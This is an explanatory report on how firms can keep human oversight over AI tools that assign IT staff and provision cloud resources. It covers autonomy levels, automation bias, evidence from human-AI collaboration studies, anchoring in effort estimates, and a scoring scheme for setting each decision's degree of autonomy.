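# Human oversight of AI tools that assign staff and provision resources in IT projects

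## The decisions, the tools and the degrees of autonomy

Managers of IT projects have to allocate people's working time and computing power. They used to decide themselves which developer took which task, how many hours each project got and which servers a team could run. Software now drafts many of these decisions, and some of it also carries them out.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one trained person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The supervisor considers oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions, so a signature that changes nothing does not count.

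Resource assignment means deciding which people, hours or budget go to which project or task. Provisioning means creating, resizing or deleting computing resources such as servers, storage, databases and cloud accounts. A proposal is an assignment or change that a tool suggests before anyone acts on it.

### Three kinds of decision

The most familiar decision is assigning a developer to a task, which determines that person's work for the next days or weeks. ServiceNow sells software that IT departments use to run their projects, and its *Assign a resource using AI resource finder* describes a typical case. When a project task has nobody assigned to it, the manager opens the resource finder, which lists people with a percentage "fit score", their availability and a short written rationale. The manager picks a name, checks how the hours would be distributed, and confirms.

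Sharing capacity between projects affects whole teams. Two projects may need the same team in the same sprint, a fixed period of work that often lasts two weeks. The auto-scheduler in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking software work, handles such conflicts. According to Atlassian's *How does the Auto-scheduler in my plan work?*, it allocates capacity to work items in ranked order, so the higher-ranked project gets the sprint and the other waits. It also takes into account estimates, team size, the team's usual pace and dependencies between items.

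The results depend heavily on how people have filled in the plan. The scheduler can assign dates to an item without an estimate but doesn't count it against the team's capacity, so a team with many such items looks less busy than it is. The scheduler also assumes that only one person works on a "story" (a small item), while the whole team can work on an "epic" (a large one) at once. In Atlassian's example, a ten-point item takes three sprints as a story and one as an epic. Mislabelling a story as an epic can therefore produce a schedule that the team can't meet.

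Changing cloud resources is the decision most managers have the least experience with. For example, an engineer might try to save money by switching a rented virtual machine, which is a simulated computer in a provider's data centre, from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider may take back at short notice. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, point out that this switch destroys the machine and builds a new one, whereas attaching an extra disk leaves it running. Their prototype agents, built on GPT-4-era models, succeeded in between a third and two thirds of update trials, and did worse when the update required destroying the machine. Models have improved enormously since then, but switching to "spot" still means destroying the machine.

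From here on, this report uses an invented IT services firm with 60 staff as its example. The firm's planning tool proposes 100 staff assignments a month, and its provisioning agent proposes 1,000 changes a month to servers, storage and cloud accounts. Over 21 working days, that is about five assignments and 48 changes a day. A manager can discuss five assignments with the people concerned, but reviewing 48 changes at ten minutes each would take one engineer the whole day.

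### How the tools reach a proposal

An optimiser starts from a list of people and tasks, some rules that no solution may break, and a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. It then searches the permitted combinations for the best one. Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy (2025), in *Adaptive Efficiency Optimization in SDLC*, give a version for software projects. Every task must go to exactly one person who has the required skill. The target workload is the total of all estimated task hours divided by the number of people. Each person's own workload is the sum of

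estimated hours ÷ efficiency

over that person's tasks, so a ten-hour task counts as ten hours for a developer with an efficiency of 1 and as twenty for a developer with 0.5. The optimiser looks for the assignment in which the person furthest from the target is as close to it as possible.

A second version adds a cost for each pairing of person and task, based on time, missing skills and the task's difficulty relative to the person's performance rating. A single weight sets how much an even workload counts against low cost. Kumar and colleagues start by counting the two equally, then tune the weight on simulated data. In a real firm, setting that weight is a management decision, even if it is made in a settings file.

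Commercial optimisers work similarly. Microsoft's *Overview of Resource Scheduling Optimization* describes software that schedules many jobs at once for field technicians and service staff, whose work is related to IT projects but distinct from them. Customers rank the software's goals, such as best matching skill level or earliest start, and it considers higher-ranked goals first, according to Microsoft's *Define optimization goals*. For projects, Microsoft's *Schedule assistant* describes a more limited tool. It recommends available people with the right skills, and a manager books them.

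Models trained on past assignments instead use records of who did which work and how it turned out to predict how well a given person would do on a new task. Researchers have tried neural networks for this, and Kumar and colleagues repeat the common criticism that such models are hard to interpret. ServiceNow's *Using Resource Management Workspace* describes a similar current product, which recommends people based on their skills, capacity and allocation history. But ServiceNow calls the product's fit score deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score. Generative AI writes only the rationale, so a manager who finds it persuasive is responding to a commentary written after the score was calculated. Because similar past work raises the score, a developer who did the database jobs last year will tend to rank highest for them this year.

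Autoscalers adjust capacity to match measured load. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a service that runs as a single copy, so requests pile up whenever traffic surges. It suggests using the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, a component of Kubernetes, a common system for running software in many identical copies. The autoscaler multiplies the number of copies by the measured load, divides by the target load and rounds up, so four copies running at 75 per cent of processor capacity, against a target of 50 per cent, become six. Nobody approves each change, but engineers choose the target and the smallest and largest number of copies beforehand. These settings are an example of limits set in advance, which are the permissions, quotas and automatic rules that restrict what a tool can do.

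Language-model agents are the newest kind. An agent, in the sense used here, is an AI system that carries out several steps with software tools and so goes beyond giving advice. For cloud work, agents commonly rely on infrastructure as code: engineers describe the computing resources they want in text files, and software compares the files with what exists and makes whatever changes are needed. Pulumi, a maker of such software, has an agent named Neo. In an example from Pulumi's *Tasks*, a user asks Neo to update some outdated cloud functions (small programs that the cloud provider runs on demand). Neo

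- finds the functions that use the old version,
- works out the right new version for each,
- edits the code,
- runs a preview to check the changes, and
- opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues can review.

AWS has an agent for running systems and handling their failures. Before making a repair, the agent shows the user the exact operation, the resource it would affect and how to reverse it. AWS states that nothing runs until the user approves.

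Some agents now help with staffing too. The Staffing Agent from Certinia, which makes software for service businesses, takes a person and a range of dates and drafts a plan for moving that person's assignments to others. It makes the swaps once the user confirms. An administrator decides beforehand how much role, region, skills and other attributes count in the search for a replacement. Only a limited group of early customers has it so far. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes a research agent that accepts goals in ordinary language. Its language model processes task descriptions and feedback, while a separate scheduler handles deadlines and daily working capacity. Maritan tested it in a simulated consulting firm, so it is unknown how real consultants would respond to it.

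### Four degrees of autonomy

The same tool can have more or less freedom to act. The degree of autonomy is how far it may go alone.

| Degree | What the tool may do | In the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Put forward proposals; people carry out any change themselves | The planning tool suggests a developer, and a manager makes the booking |
| Act after approval | Carry out a proposal once a person has consented | The provisioning agent asks to enlarge a database, and waits |
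| Act within set limits, with later review | Act alone inside fixed bounds; people check afterwards | The agent adds storage to test servers up to a quota, and an engineer reads the log on Friday |
| Act freely | Act alone on its own judgement | The agent builds and deletes machines as it sees fit |

Approval is a person's consent to a tool's proposal, required before the proposal takes effect. An override is a person's decision to change or reject the proposal.

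Scales like this one are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back through the levels for self-driving cars to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can do little but watch. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is closest to the four degrees above, with levels for proposing only, acting after approval and acting within a bounded authority. Its top level lets an agent delegate to other agents, but still within bounds, so the scale has no level for acting freely.

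Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended all day therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every action. This means a firm can buy a stronger model without reducing its oversight. The makers of several cloud agents let customers choose the level of autonomy.

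Approval is also separate from access. Microsoft's *Run modes*, the guide to its Azure SRE Agent for cloud operations, explains that the run mode determines whether the agent asks for approval before acting, while permissions determine whether it can access a resource. An agent that always asks for approval may still have access to every server the firm owns.

A tool can have more autonomy in practice than on paper. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but according to the European Union report they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The report argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's advice. On that view, if a manager at the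 invented firm clicks through 100 suggested assignments a month, the tool is in effect making those assignments, even if it is officially advisory.

### People and machines

Blast radius is the number of systems, people or customers that one wrong action can harm. Engineers use the term for technical changes, and AWS uses it when describing how its agent considers everything that depends on new code when reviewing that code. Yang and colleagues note that a change to one cloud resource may force changes in others, so the radius is easy to underestimate.

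Damage to machines happens quickly. In Microsoft's example, restarting one slow application may take it offline for 30 to 60 seconds, which is tolerable at night but less so during a sale. Agents also work faster than anyone can follow. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an executive's claim that his company's agent can build and roll out a security patch, within the customer's approval rules, in milliseconds to seconds. That is a sales claim, and the build alone would often take longer, but the trend is clearly toward faster action.

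Machine changes have advantages for the overseer, though. An engineer can preview many of them, try them on a copy that no customer uses, and reverse them if they go wrong, except when they delete data that has no backup.

Nobody can preview how an assignment will affect a person over the next six months. A developer who keeps getting maintenance work may take a year to notice that colleagues have moved ahead, and the firm may find out only when the developer resigns. A manager can change the assignment then, but can't recover the lost year. People have preferences too, and Maritan's model includes those about tasks and teammates. Workers can ask to leave a task, and a supervisor can grant the request and order a new schedule. A supervisor can also insist on a task because it would teach someone a new skill, even if an optimiser set to maximise only current efficiency would avoid it. Staff,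 unlike servers, also have legal rights over their data and against discrimination.

The optimiser from Kumar and colleagues shows how much can hang on a small formula. After each task it sets the person's efficiency for that skill to

the smaller of 1 and (estimated time ÷ actual time)

and it then removes people whose efficiency is 0.1 or lower. Suppose someone estimates a job at two hours and it would take anybody twenty. The developer who gets it scores 0.1 and leaves the pool, with no further tasks on which to repair the score. The estimate was at fault and the developer pays for it. Finishing early earns nothing, since the score stops at 1. Kumar and colleagues ran this on simulated employees, who don't mind. At a real firm, somebody would have to notice.

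### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a medical example from the European Union report, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. According to the report, people may accept a tool's output because they feel unqualified to question a complex calculation, or because they fear the consequences of overriding a tool that later proves right. An engineer at the invented firm who is on the fortieth change of the day has both reasons to accept the output, and is probably also tired.

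Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. A manager who has seen the planning tool make one absurd suggestion may ignore its good ones for months.

Whether a tool helps depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that, of the firm's 100 monthly assignments, the manager alone would get 70 right, the tool alone 80, and the manager using the tool 75. This is augmentation, because the manager does better with AI than without it. It is not synergy, which requires people with AI to do better than both people alone and AI alone. By this count, the firm would do better if the tool made the assignments alone.

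For the provisioning agent, the detection rate matters more. This is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer catches. If ten of the month's 1,000 changes would do harm and the engineer stops six, the rate is 60 per cent. The firm can't calculate the rate from ordinary work because it doesn't know about every harmful change the engineer missed. It can estimate the rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

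## When AI advice makes planning decisions better or worse

The invented firm's manager gets 75 of 100 assignments right with the planning tool's help, while the tool alone gets 80. Their chance of beating 80 together depends mostly on the assignments where they disagree. For example, working separately, both might get the same 60 assignments right, only the tool another 20, only the manager another 10, and neither the last 10.

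A manager who always recognised the better choice would score 90, while one who tossed a coin in the 30 cases where only the manager or the tool is right would score about 75 (60 plus half of the 30). To beat the tool by choosing between the two answers, the manager has to choose correctly in more than 20 of those 30 cases. Augmentation is therefore fairly easy to achieve, because it only requires that the tool is better than the manager and that the manager sometimes follows it. Synergy requires a manager who can tell when the tool is wrong, or a conversation with the tool that leads to answers neither would have found alone.

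### What the pooled experiments show

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which presents a self-updating meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and recalculate the averages on a schedule. The run of 26 October 2026 combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size is one measured difference between two conditions, and a single experiment can supply several.

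The experiments scored very different things, such as speed, accuracy and creative quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A small correction keeps g from being too large in very small experiments. If managers working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means managers with AI average 75.

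People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people working without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone.

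A firm can easily make the same omission if it only compares its managers' results before and after it buys a planning tool. It will see any improvement, but it won't learn whether the tool would have done better alone.

The same three researchers published an earlier meta-analysis in 2024. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of them work. The Living Library gives the search period as January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The 2026 analysis draws on almost entirely different studies, so the shortfall is hard to attribute to one generation of AI. The two analyses don't show that the shortfall has grown, because the 95 per cent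 confidence interval around the 2026 estimate of −0.35 runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the earlier estimate.

Some conditions went with better results:

- People gained much more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone. The AI's lead was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. In tasks that involved creating something, the two were about level.
- Dividing the work, so that people and AI handled different parts of a task, went with larger gains over people alone and with better results against the stronger of the two.
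- Explanations from the AI went with larger gains over people alone.
- Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less than other participants.

Assigning staff is a decision, so a manager who uses a good planning tool is likely to do better than without it, but may well do worse than the tool alone. The 2024 analysis found that combining people and AI was most promising in creative work and in tasks where people outperformed the AI. The latter fits the coin-toss example, because a person who is better at the task is also more likely to notice a bad proposal.

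These patterns are tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each condition separately, although the conditions overlap, and they call the results exploratory. More than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one tool. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished and that the estimate of 0.53 is too high. The finding on synergy is fairly robust, because removing eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall only to −0.20.

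### Why another study found synergy

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. It reanalysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. Working with a chatbot raised people's results by an estimated 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Llama.

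The disagreement is partly about definitions. Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as improvement from the joint process that neither partner's own contribution can explain. Their gain of 16 to 24 points compares people using AI with people working alone, so it measures augmentation in the terms used here. Vaccaro and colleagues use a stricter test, comparing the combination with the better of the two alone. But the averages in Riedl and Weidmann's data pass that test too, since people with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone. Definitions therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, and the setting probably matters more.

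In this setting, people could ask the AI for the steps, point out a mistake or try another approach. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. With GPT-4o, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29 per cent of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6 per cent.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to older data from 1,621 people who received an AI recommendation with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. Almost all their gain came from accepting advice that happened to be right. They achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the gain they would have made by always choosing the better of their own answer and the AI's. On every item where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

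Most staffing tools, including ServiceNow's resource finder, resemble this one-way advice. A tool that the manager could question ("Who else could do this, and what would be late?") would be closer to the chat, but it would be rash to expect the same gains. Each quiz question had one right answer and earned ten cents, but the quality of an assignment may take months to show, and people may never agree on it. Riedl and Weidmann list workflow planning and software development among the settings that still need testing.

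A firm shouldn't assume that its best planner will also be the best judge of an AI tool's plans. The researchers found that the people who did best alone were only somewhat more likely to do best with the AI (the correlation was 0.34). People gained more from the AI if their messages took account of what it knew and could do, but these people were no better at solving problems alone. The researchers judged this skill from the messages themselves, so it may partly be a matter of writing clear requests.

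### The sprint-planning experiment

Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, tested AI on project planning at Vierra Digital, an agency with 35 to 50 staff that works in two-week sprints. Three teams each built the same web page for a client. Each team had a product owner, who decides what the product needs; a Scrum Master, who looks after the team's way of working; and four developers. The teams had similar experience, and nobody served on more than one. The page came to 47 story points, a unit that combines the size, complexity and risk of a task, and each team had three sprints to build it.

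One team carried out a plan made entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, which wrote the backlog (the list of work to do), estimated each item, forecast the team's pace, flagged risks and put the tasks in order. Another team planned without AI in the usual meetings and set aside time to discuss risks. For the hybrid team, Claude drafted the backlog, the forecast and a list of risks before each planning meeting. The team then checked the estimates and had to hold a structured session to identify risks and write down its assumptions.

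Partway through the second sprint, the client asked every team to replace the ready-made animation library in the specification with a custom-built one because of licensing concerns. The researchers measured how long each team took to recover.

| | AI only | People only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Total completion time | 78.5 hours | 91 hours | 82 hours |
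| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Risks written down in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Rework rate | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Recovery from the scope change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost, as reported | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The risk capture rate is the number of risks a team had written down divided by the number that materialised. The client compared the pages without knowing which team had planned each one, and preferred the hybrid team's.

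One problem caused most of the AI-only team's rework. The client had specified a library of ready-made page components, and Claude chose a styling framework that didn't work with it. The team discovered this when the integration was 60 per cent done, and spent 7.2 hours repairing work it had already marked complete. The people-only team had listed the same risk during planning and spent 1.5 hours checking for it, which avoided the problem.

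### How much the sprint experiment can prove

Only one team used each method, so differences between the teams could have produced the same results. The AI-only team may have had weaker developers, or someone on the people-only team may have used that component library before. Having three sprints per team doesn't solve this, because the same people worked on the same page in all three.

The hybrid team also had an advantage because Caraeni and colleagues designed its procedure after seeing how the other two teams had fared. By then the agency had already built the page twice. The procedure required the team to look for risks that Claude had missed, and such risks had caused the AI-only team's problems. A people-only team with the same structured session might have done just as well. The experiment can't separate the benefit of Claude's draft from the benefit of the structured session.

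The AI-only team captured 4 of 11 risks, the people-only team 11 of 14 and the hybrid team 13 of 15. Teams building the same page should face roughly the same risks, yet the total rises with the number that each team wrote down. If each team had faced 15 risks, the capture rates would be 27, 73 and 87 per cent, and the order would be the same. The breakdown by type of risk also shows the hybrid team capturing 100 per cent in every category, which is impossible if the team missed two of its 15 risks.

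The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In comparisons with the AI-only team, Caraeni and colleagues reported p-values of .007 for the hybrid team's risk capture, .013 for the people-only team's risk capture, and .027 for the hybrid team's second-sprint rework. These values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The more common two-sided tests would give .014, .026 and .054, and the last is above the usual threshold of .05.

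The rework result has a bigger problem, which is that the reported t-value, the statistic behind the p-value, does not match the rework rates. The AI-only team's rates in the three sprints were 2.3, 20.5 and 12.9 per cent, and the hybrid team's were 2.0, 11.3 and 9.7 per cent. A paired test on these numbers gives a t-value of about 1.6, but Caraeni and colleagues reported 4.12. The two-sided p-value for 1.6 is about .25, so chance could easily explain the difference between the teams. The AI-only team did only four hours more rework than the hybrid team, which is less time than it lost to the styling framework alone.

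Caraeni and colleagues conclude that hybrid planning costs only 1 per cent more than AI-only planning. But they charged each planning meeting at $47 an hour, the rate for one person. If all six members attended for 1.8 hours, the hybrid team's planning cost $508, not $85. That would raise its total to $4,695, about 11 per cent more than the AI-only team's. The same correction would raise the people-only team's total to $5,936, so hybrid planning would still be about a fifth cheaper than planning without AI. The researchers separately credit the AI-only team with the lowest cost per story point, but this figure only repeats its completion time, because the hourly rate and the number of points are both 47.

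The experiment therefore offers a plausible explanation of how an AI-written plan can go wrong, but little evidence of how often that happens or how much a hybrid procedure would help elsewhere. It is not yet enough to support the framework for dividing planning tasks that Caraeni and colleagues base on it. Their explanations are more useful than their percentages and have some support from other studies.

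### What the tool doesn't know

According to Caraeni and colleagues, all seven risks that the AI-only team was unprepared for depended on the client's particular technical environment. Besides the styling framework, they included an expiring access token for an outside service, a font that wasn't available and a layout that didn't fit mobile screens. Facts like these are in a client's systems or a colleague's memory, and a model can use them only if it has access. The researchers used Claude through its chat website. An agent that could read the client's code might well have detected the incompatible framework, but it still couldn't have used what the client had told the product owner on the phone.

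People also overlook risks. The people-only team didn't notice that an outside service was about to retire the version the page relied on. Caraeni and colleagues think this was because the team mostly considered risks it remembered from recent projects. In the hybrid team, Claude's list prompted people to consider a wider range of risks. The team then added old, undocumented styling rules in the client's existing template, a risk that neither of the other teams had written down. The researchers estimate that this saved five to seven hours of rework.

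This fits the meta-analysis's finding that dividing the work is associated with better results. At the invented firm, the planning tool can search all 60 employees for the three with the right skills and enough free hours. The manager may know that one of them has promised another client a handover that week, which isn't in the tool's data. If the manager only checks whether the tool's first choice has the right skills, that knowledge isn't used.

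### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number that one has just seen, even if it has little to do with the question. Çalıklı and Alhamed (2025), in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, describe an experiment from 2005 in which Aranda and Easterbrook asked people to estimate the same software project. Some participants found an implausible estimate of 2 months in the project documents, and others one of 20 months. Their own estimates averaged 5.1 and 15.4 months. The anchoring index measures how much of the gap between the anchors passes into the estimates:

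anchoring index = difference between the estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

The index here is 10.3 ÷ 18, or 0.57. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

The wording of a question can also act as an anchor. In a 2010 experiment by Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, software professionals asked how much effort a small system would take gave a median estimate of 220 hours. Others, asked first how much of it they could finish in a week and then how long the rest would take, gave a median of 85 hours.

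Çalıklı and Alhamed found that language models make the same mistake. They took 704 work items from three open-source projects and asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 for estimates in both forms. GPT-4's median estimate fell from 4,000 hours to 150 when the question mentioned a working week of 30 hours. It rose to 220 when the period was 60 hours and to 360 when it was 120. Current models are much better and may be steadier, but a firm can check its own tool in a few minutes by asking the same question both ways.

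A manager can introduce an anchor into the tool's estimate without noticing. If a manager asks the tool how much of a project the team can finish in two weeks, the tool may return a low estimate for the whole project. The manager then shows the estimate to the team, and the developers mistake it for an independent opinion.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether seeing an AI's estimate moves developers' own effort estimates towards it. The closest recent evidence on numerical estimates comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates first alone and then with an AI's figure in view. On average, their final estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether that made them more or less accurate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

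If developers behaved the same way, someone who thinks a task needs ten days and then sees an AI estimate of four would settle on seven. That helps if the task takes five days and hurts if it takes twelve. Moving towards another estimate can be reasonable. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether the term fits, since people may be deferring to a source they think is well informed. A good tool's estimate carries information about the task, unlike an arbitrary number in a document. The firm needs people to move further towards the tool's estimate when it is right than when it is wrong. The pathologists shifted by about half whether this helped or hurt, which suggests that they weren't very good at telling good advice from bad.

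Programmers can get stuck on a first solution as well as on a first number. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals write code with AI for an hour each. The researchers labelled each action with any bias they thought it showed, and noted which actions the programmers later undid, redid or discarded. Fixation accounted for the largest number of these reversals. The sample was small and the labels relied on judgement. Undoing code is also usually much easier than moving a developer to another project mid-project.

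An obvious remedy is for people to decide before they see the AI's answer. In Muhammad, Berntsson Svensson and Inayat (2026), *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering*, participants ranked the requirements for two made-up projects, looked at an AI's ranking and could then revise their own. Most kept their original order, but they became more confident and felt the task had taken less effort. Some extra confidence is reasonable if the AI's ranking agrees with theirs, but people who become more confident regardless of the AI's ranking, without changing their own, may just have become harder to correct.

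Many software teams use planning poker to keep one person's estimate from influencing everyone else's. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) describes how developers each choose a card with their estimate and turn the cards over at the same time. They then discuss the differences, which often reveals a risk or a misunderstanding. If developers see the AI's estimate before choosing their cards, their estimates are likely to agree more and the team will have less to discuss. The team can avoid this by revealing the AI's estimate at the same time as everyone else's.

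Teams may like working with an AI whether or not it improves their estimates. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025) reports on estimation sessions in which people worked alongside AI agents. All the participants believed that agile teams would benefit from the agents, and 58 per cent thought that the agents had bridged gaps in knowledge between team members. These opinions don't measure how accurate the estimates were. A firm can check this by comparing the estimates with the hours the work took.

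### Teams that never build their own picture

A planning meeting gives the people who will do the work a shared understanding of the plan. They learn which parts depend on each other, which assumptions are shaky and who knows what. A team that receives a finished plan misses this understanding, even if the plan is good. Caraeni and colleagues use this to explain why the AI-only team needed 6.5 hours to recover from the client's change while the people-only team needed 3.8. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because they compared only one team of each kind.

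Better evidence comes from a related task, finding flaws in written software requirements. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to look for flaws such as vague wording or requirements that contradict each other. Each student inspected the requirements for two video games a week apart, one with ChatGPT and one without. Half of the students used ChatGPT first. The requirements for each game contained about 20 flaws.

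Students using ChatGPT saved no time and scored about 8 per cent lower at finding flaws, as measured by F1, which combines how many real flaws a person finds with how many false alarms they raise. Once they had found a flaw, they were just as good at judging whether it was harmful. Broccia and colleagues suggest that the students left some of the searching to ChatGPT and read the requirements less carefully. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the size of the effect is unclear. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which current models far surpass. A better model would find more flaws but wouldn't make the students read more carefully.

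Early help from ChatGPT may also have slowed learning in the experiment. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12 per cent between the sessions, while those who began with it improved by only 6 or 7 per cent. This comparison is hard to interpret because the first group gained ChatGPT for the second session and the other group lost it. A cleaner test would have some students work without AI in both sessions.

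Some experiments find no harm. In *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), 23 postgraduates decided which security features a product must have, should have, could have or could do without. Access to a language model made no significant difference to their priorities, but professional experience affected how they rated cost, risk and the impact on users. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

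Letting people think first makes the most sense for those who are still learning to plan. At the invented firm, a new project manager could plan the first few sprints with the team before opening the tool's version to compare. Vierra's people-only team spent 4.5 hours on planning, while the hybrid team spent 1.8. At that pace, planning first would take each person an extra 2.7 hours for a project of that size.

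## Deciding how much autonomy each kind of decision gets

Letting people plan before they see the tool's answer takes hours, so the invented firm can't do it for all 1,100 of its monthly proposals and has to choose which ones are worth a person's time. The simplest approach, a single autonomy setting for the provisioning agent, would either require an engineer to approve every extra gigabyte on a test server or let the agent delete a customer's data without asking anyone.

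### Listing and scoring the decisions

The firm starts by listing everything its tools can do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, defines a system's level of autonomy by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. If the planning tool only gives advice during the day but reassigns overdue tasks at night, then by this definition it assigns staff, and the reassignment needs its own line on the list.

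"Changing servers" is also too broad for one line. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that run Kubernetes systems, sorts actions by type and environment. Engineers try out code in development, rehearse its release in staging and serve customers from production. Under this design, an agent may read data and draft changes anywhere. It may make changes alone in development, must notify someone when it makes them in staging, and needs approval in production. It needs approval to delete anything even in development, and can't delete anything in production.

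The firm then scores each decision from 0 to 2 on five questions:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Takes hours to undo, or leaves some loss | Impossible to undo |
| Blast radius | One task or test system | One team or customer | Several customers or the whole firm |
| Effect on a person | None | Changes an employee's week | Affects an employee's career, pay or health |
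| Speed of harm | A weekly check is soon enough | Harm within a day | Harm within minutes |
| Missing knowledge | The tool has the relevant facts | The tool sometimes lacks one | The answer usually depends on things nobody has recorded |

Three rules, applied in order, turn the scores into a degree of autonomy:

- If the effect on a person or the missing knowledge scores 2, the tool only advises.
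- If anything else scores 2, or the effect on a person scores 1, the tool acts after approval.
- Otherwise, the tool acts within set limits and someone reviews its work later.

For ten typical decisions at the invented firm, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Reversibility | Blast radius | Person | Speed | Missing knowledge | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the status of a task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Within limits |
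| Resizing a test server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Within limits |
| Adding copies of a live service during a surge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Within limits |
| Creating a cloud account from a standard template | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Within limits |
| Enlarging a live database | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | After approval |
| Deleting live storage that looks unused | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | After approval |
| Granting access to customer data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | After approval |
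| Assigning a two-day bug fix | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | After approval |
| Giving a shared team's next sprint to one project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Advise |
| Placing a developer on a six-month project | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Advise |

These scores are judgements, and another firm might reasonably choose different ones. They shouldn't be added up, because deleting storage and placing a developer both total 7 but need different oversight. An engineer can check a deletion by confirming a few facts, such as whether a backup exists and whether any program still reads the data. A manager who only checks a proposed placement starts from the tool's suggestion, and most of what matters isn't in the tool's data.

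The table limits the tool's autonomy for every kind of decision. Even for harmless changes, a quota or spending cap adds very little work and stops an agent that has started repeating a mistake.

The scores narrow the choice but don't always settle it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that finds gaps in data and can start jobs to fill them. The agent can run the whole process, but a supervisor approves consequential actions because a badly chosen job can corrupt other data. The paper justifies this degree of autonomy partly on the grounds that people can check the agent's outputs and reverse its repairs. It also accepts a stricter version in which people carry out every repair themselves. Reversibility is only a partial safeguard, because the paper also warns that these jobs can damage data silently, and people can't reverse damage they haven't noticed.

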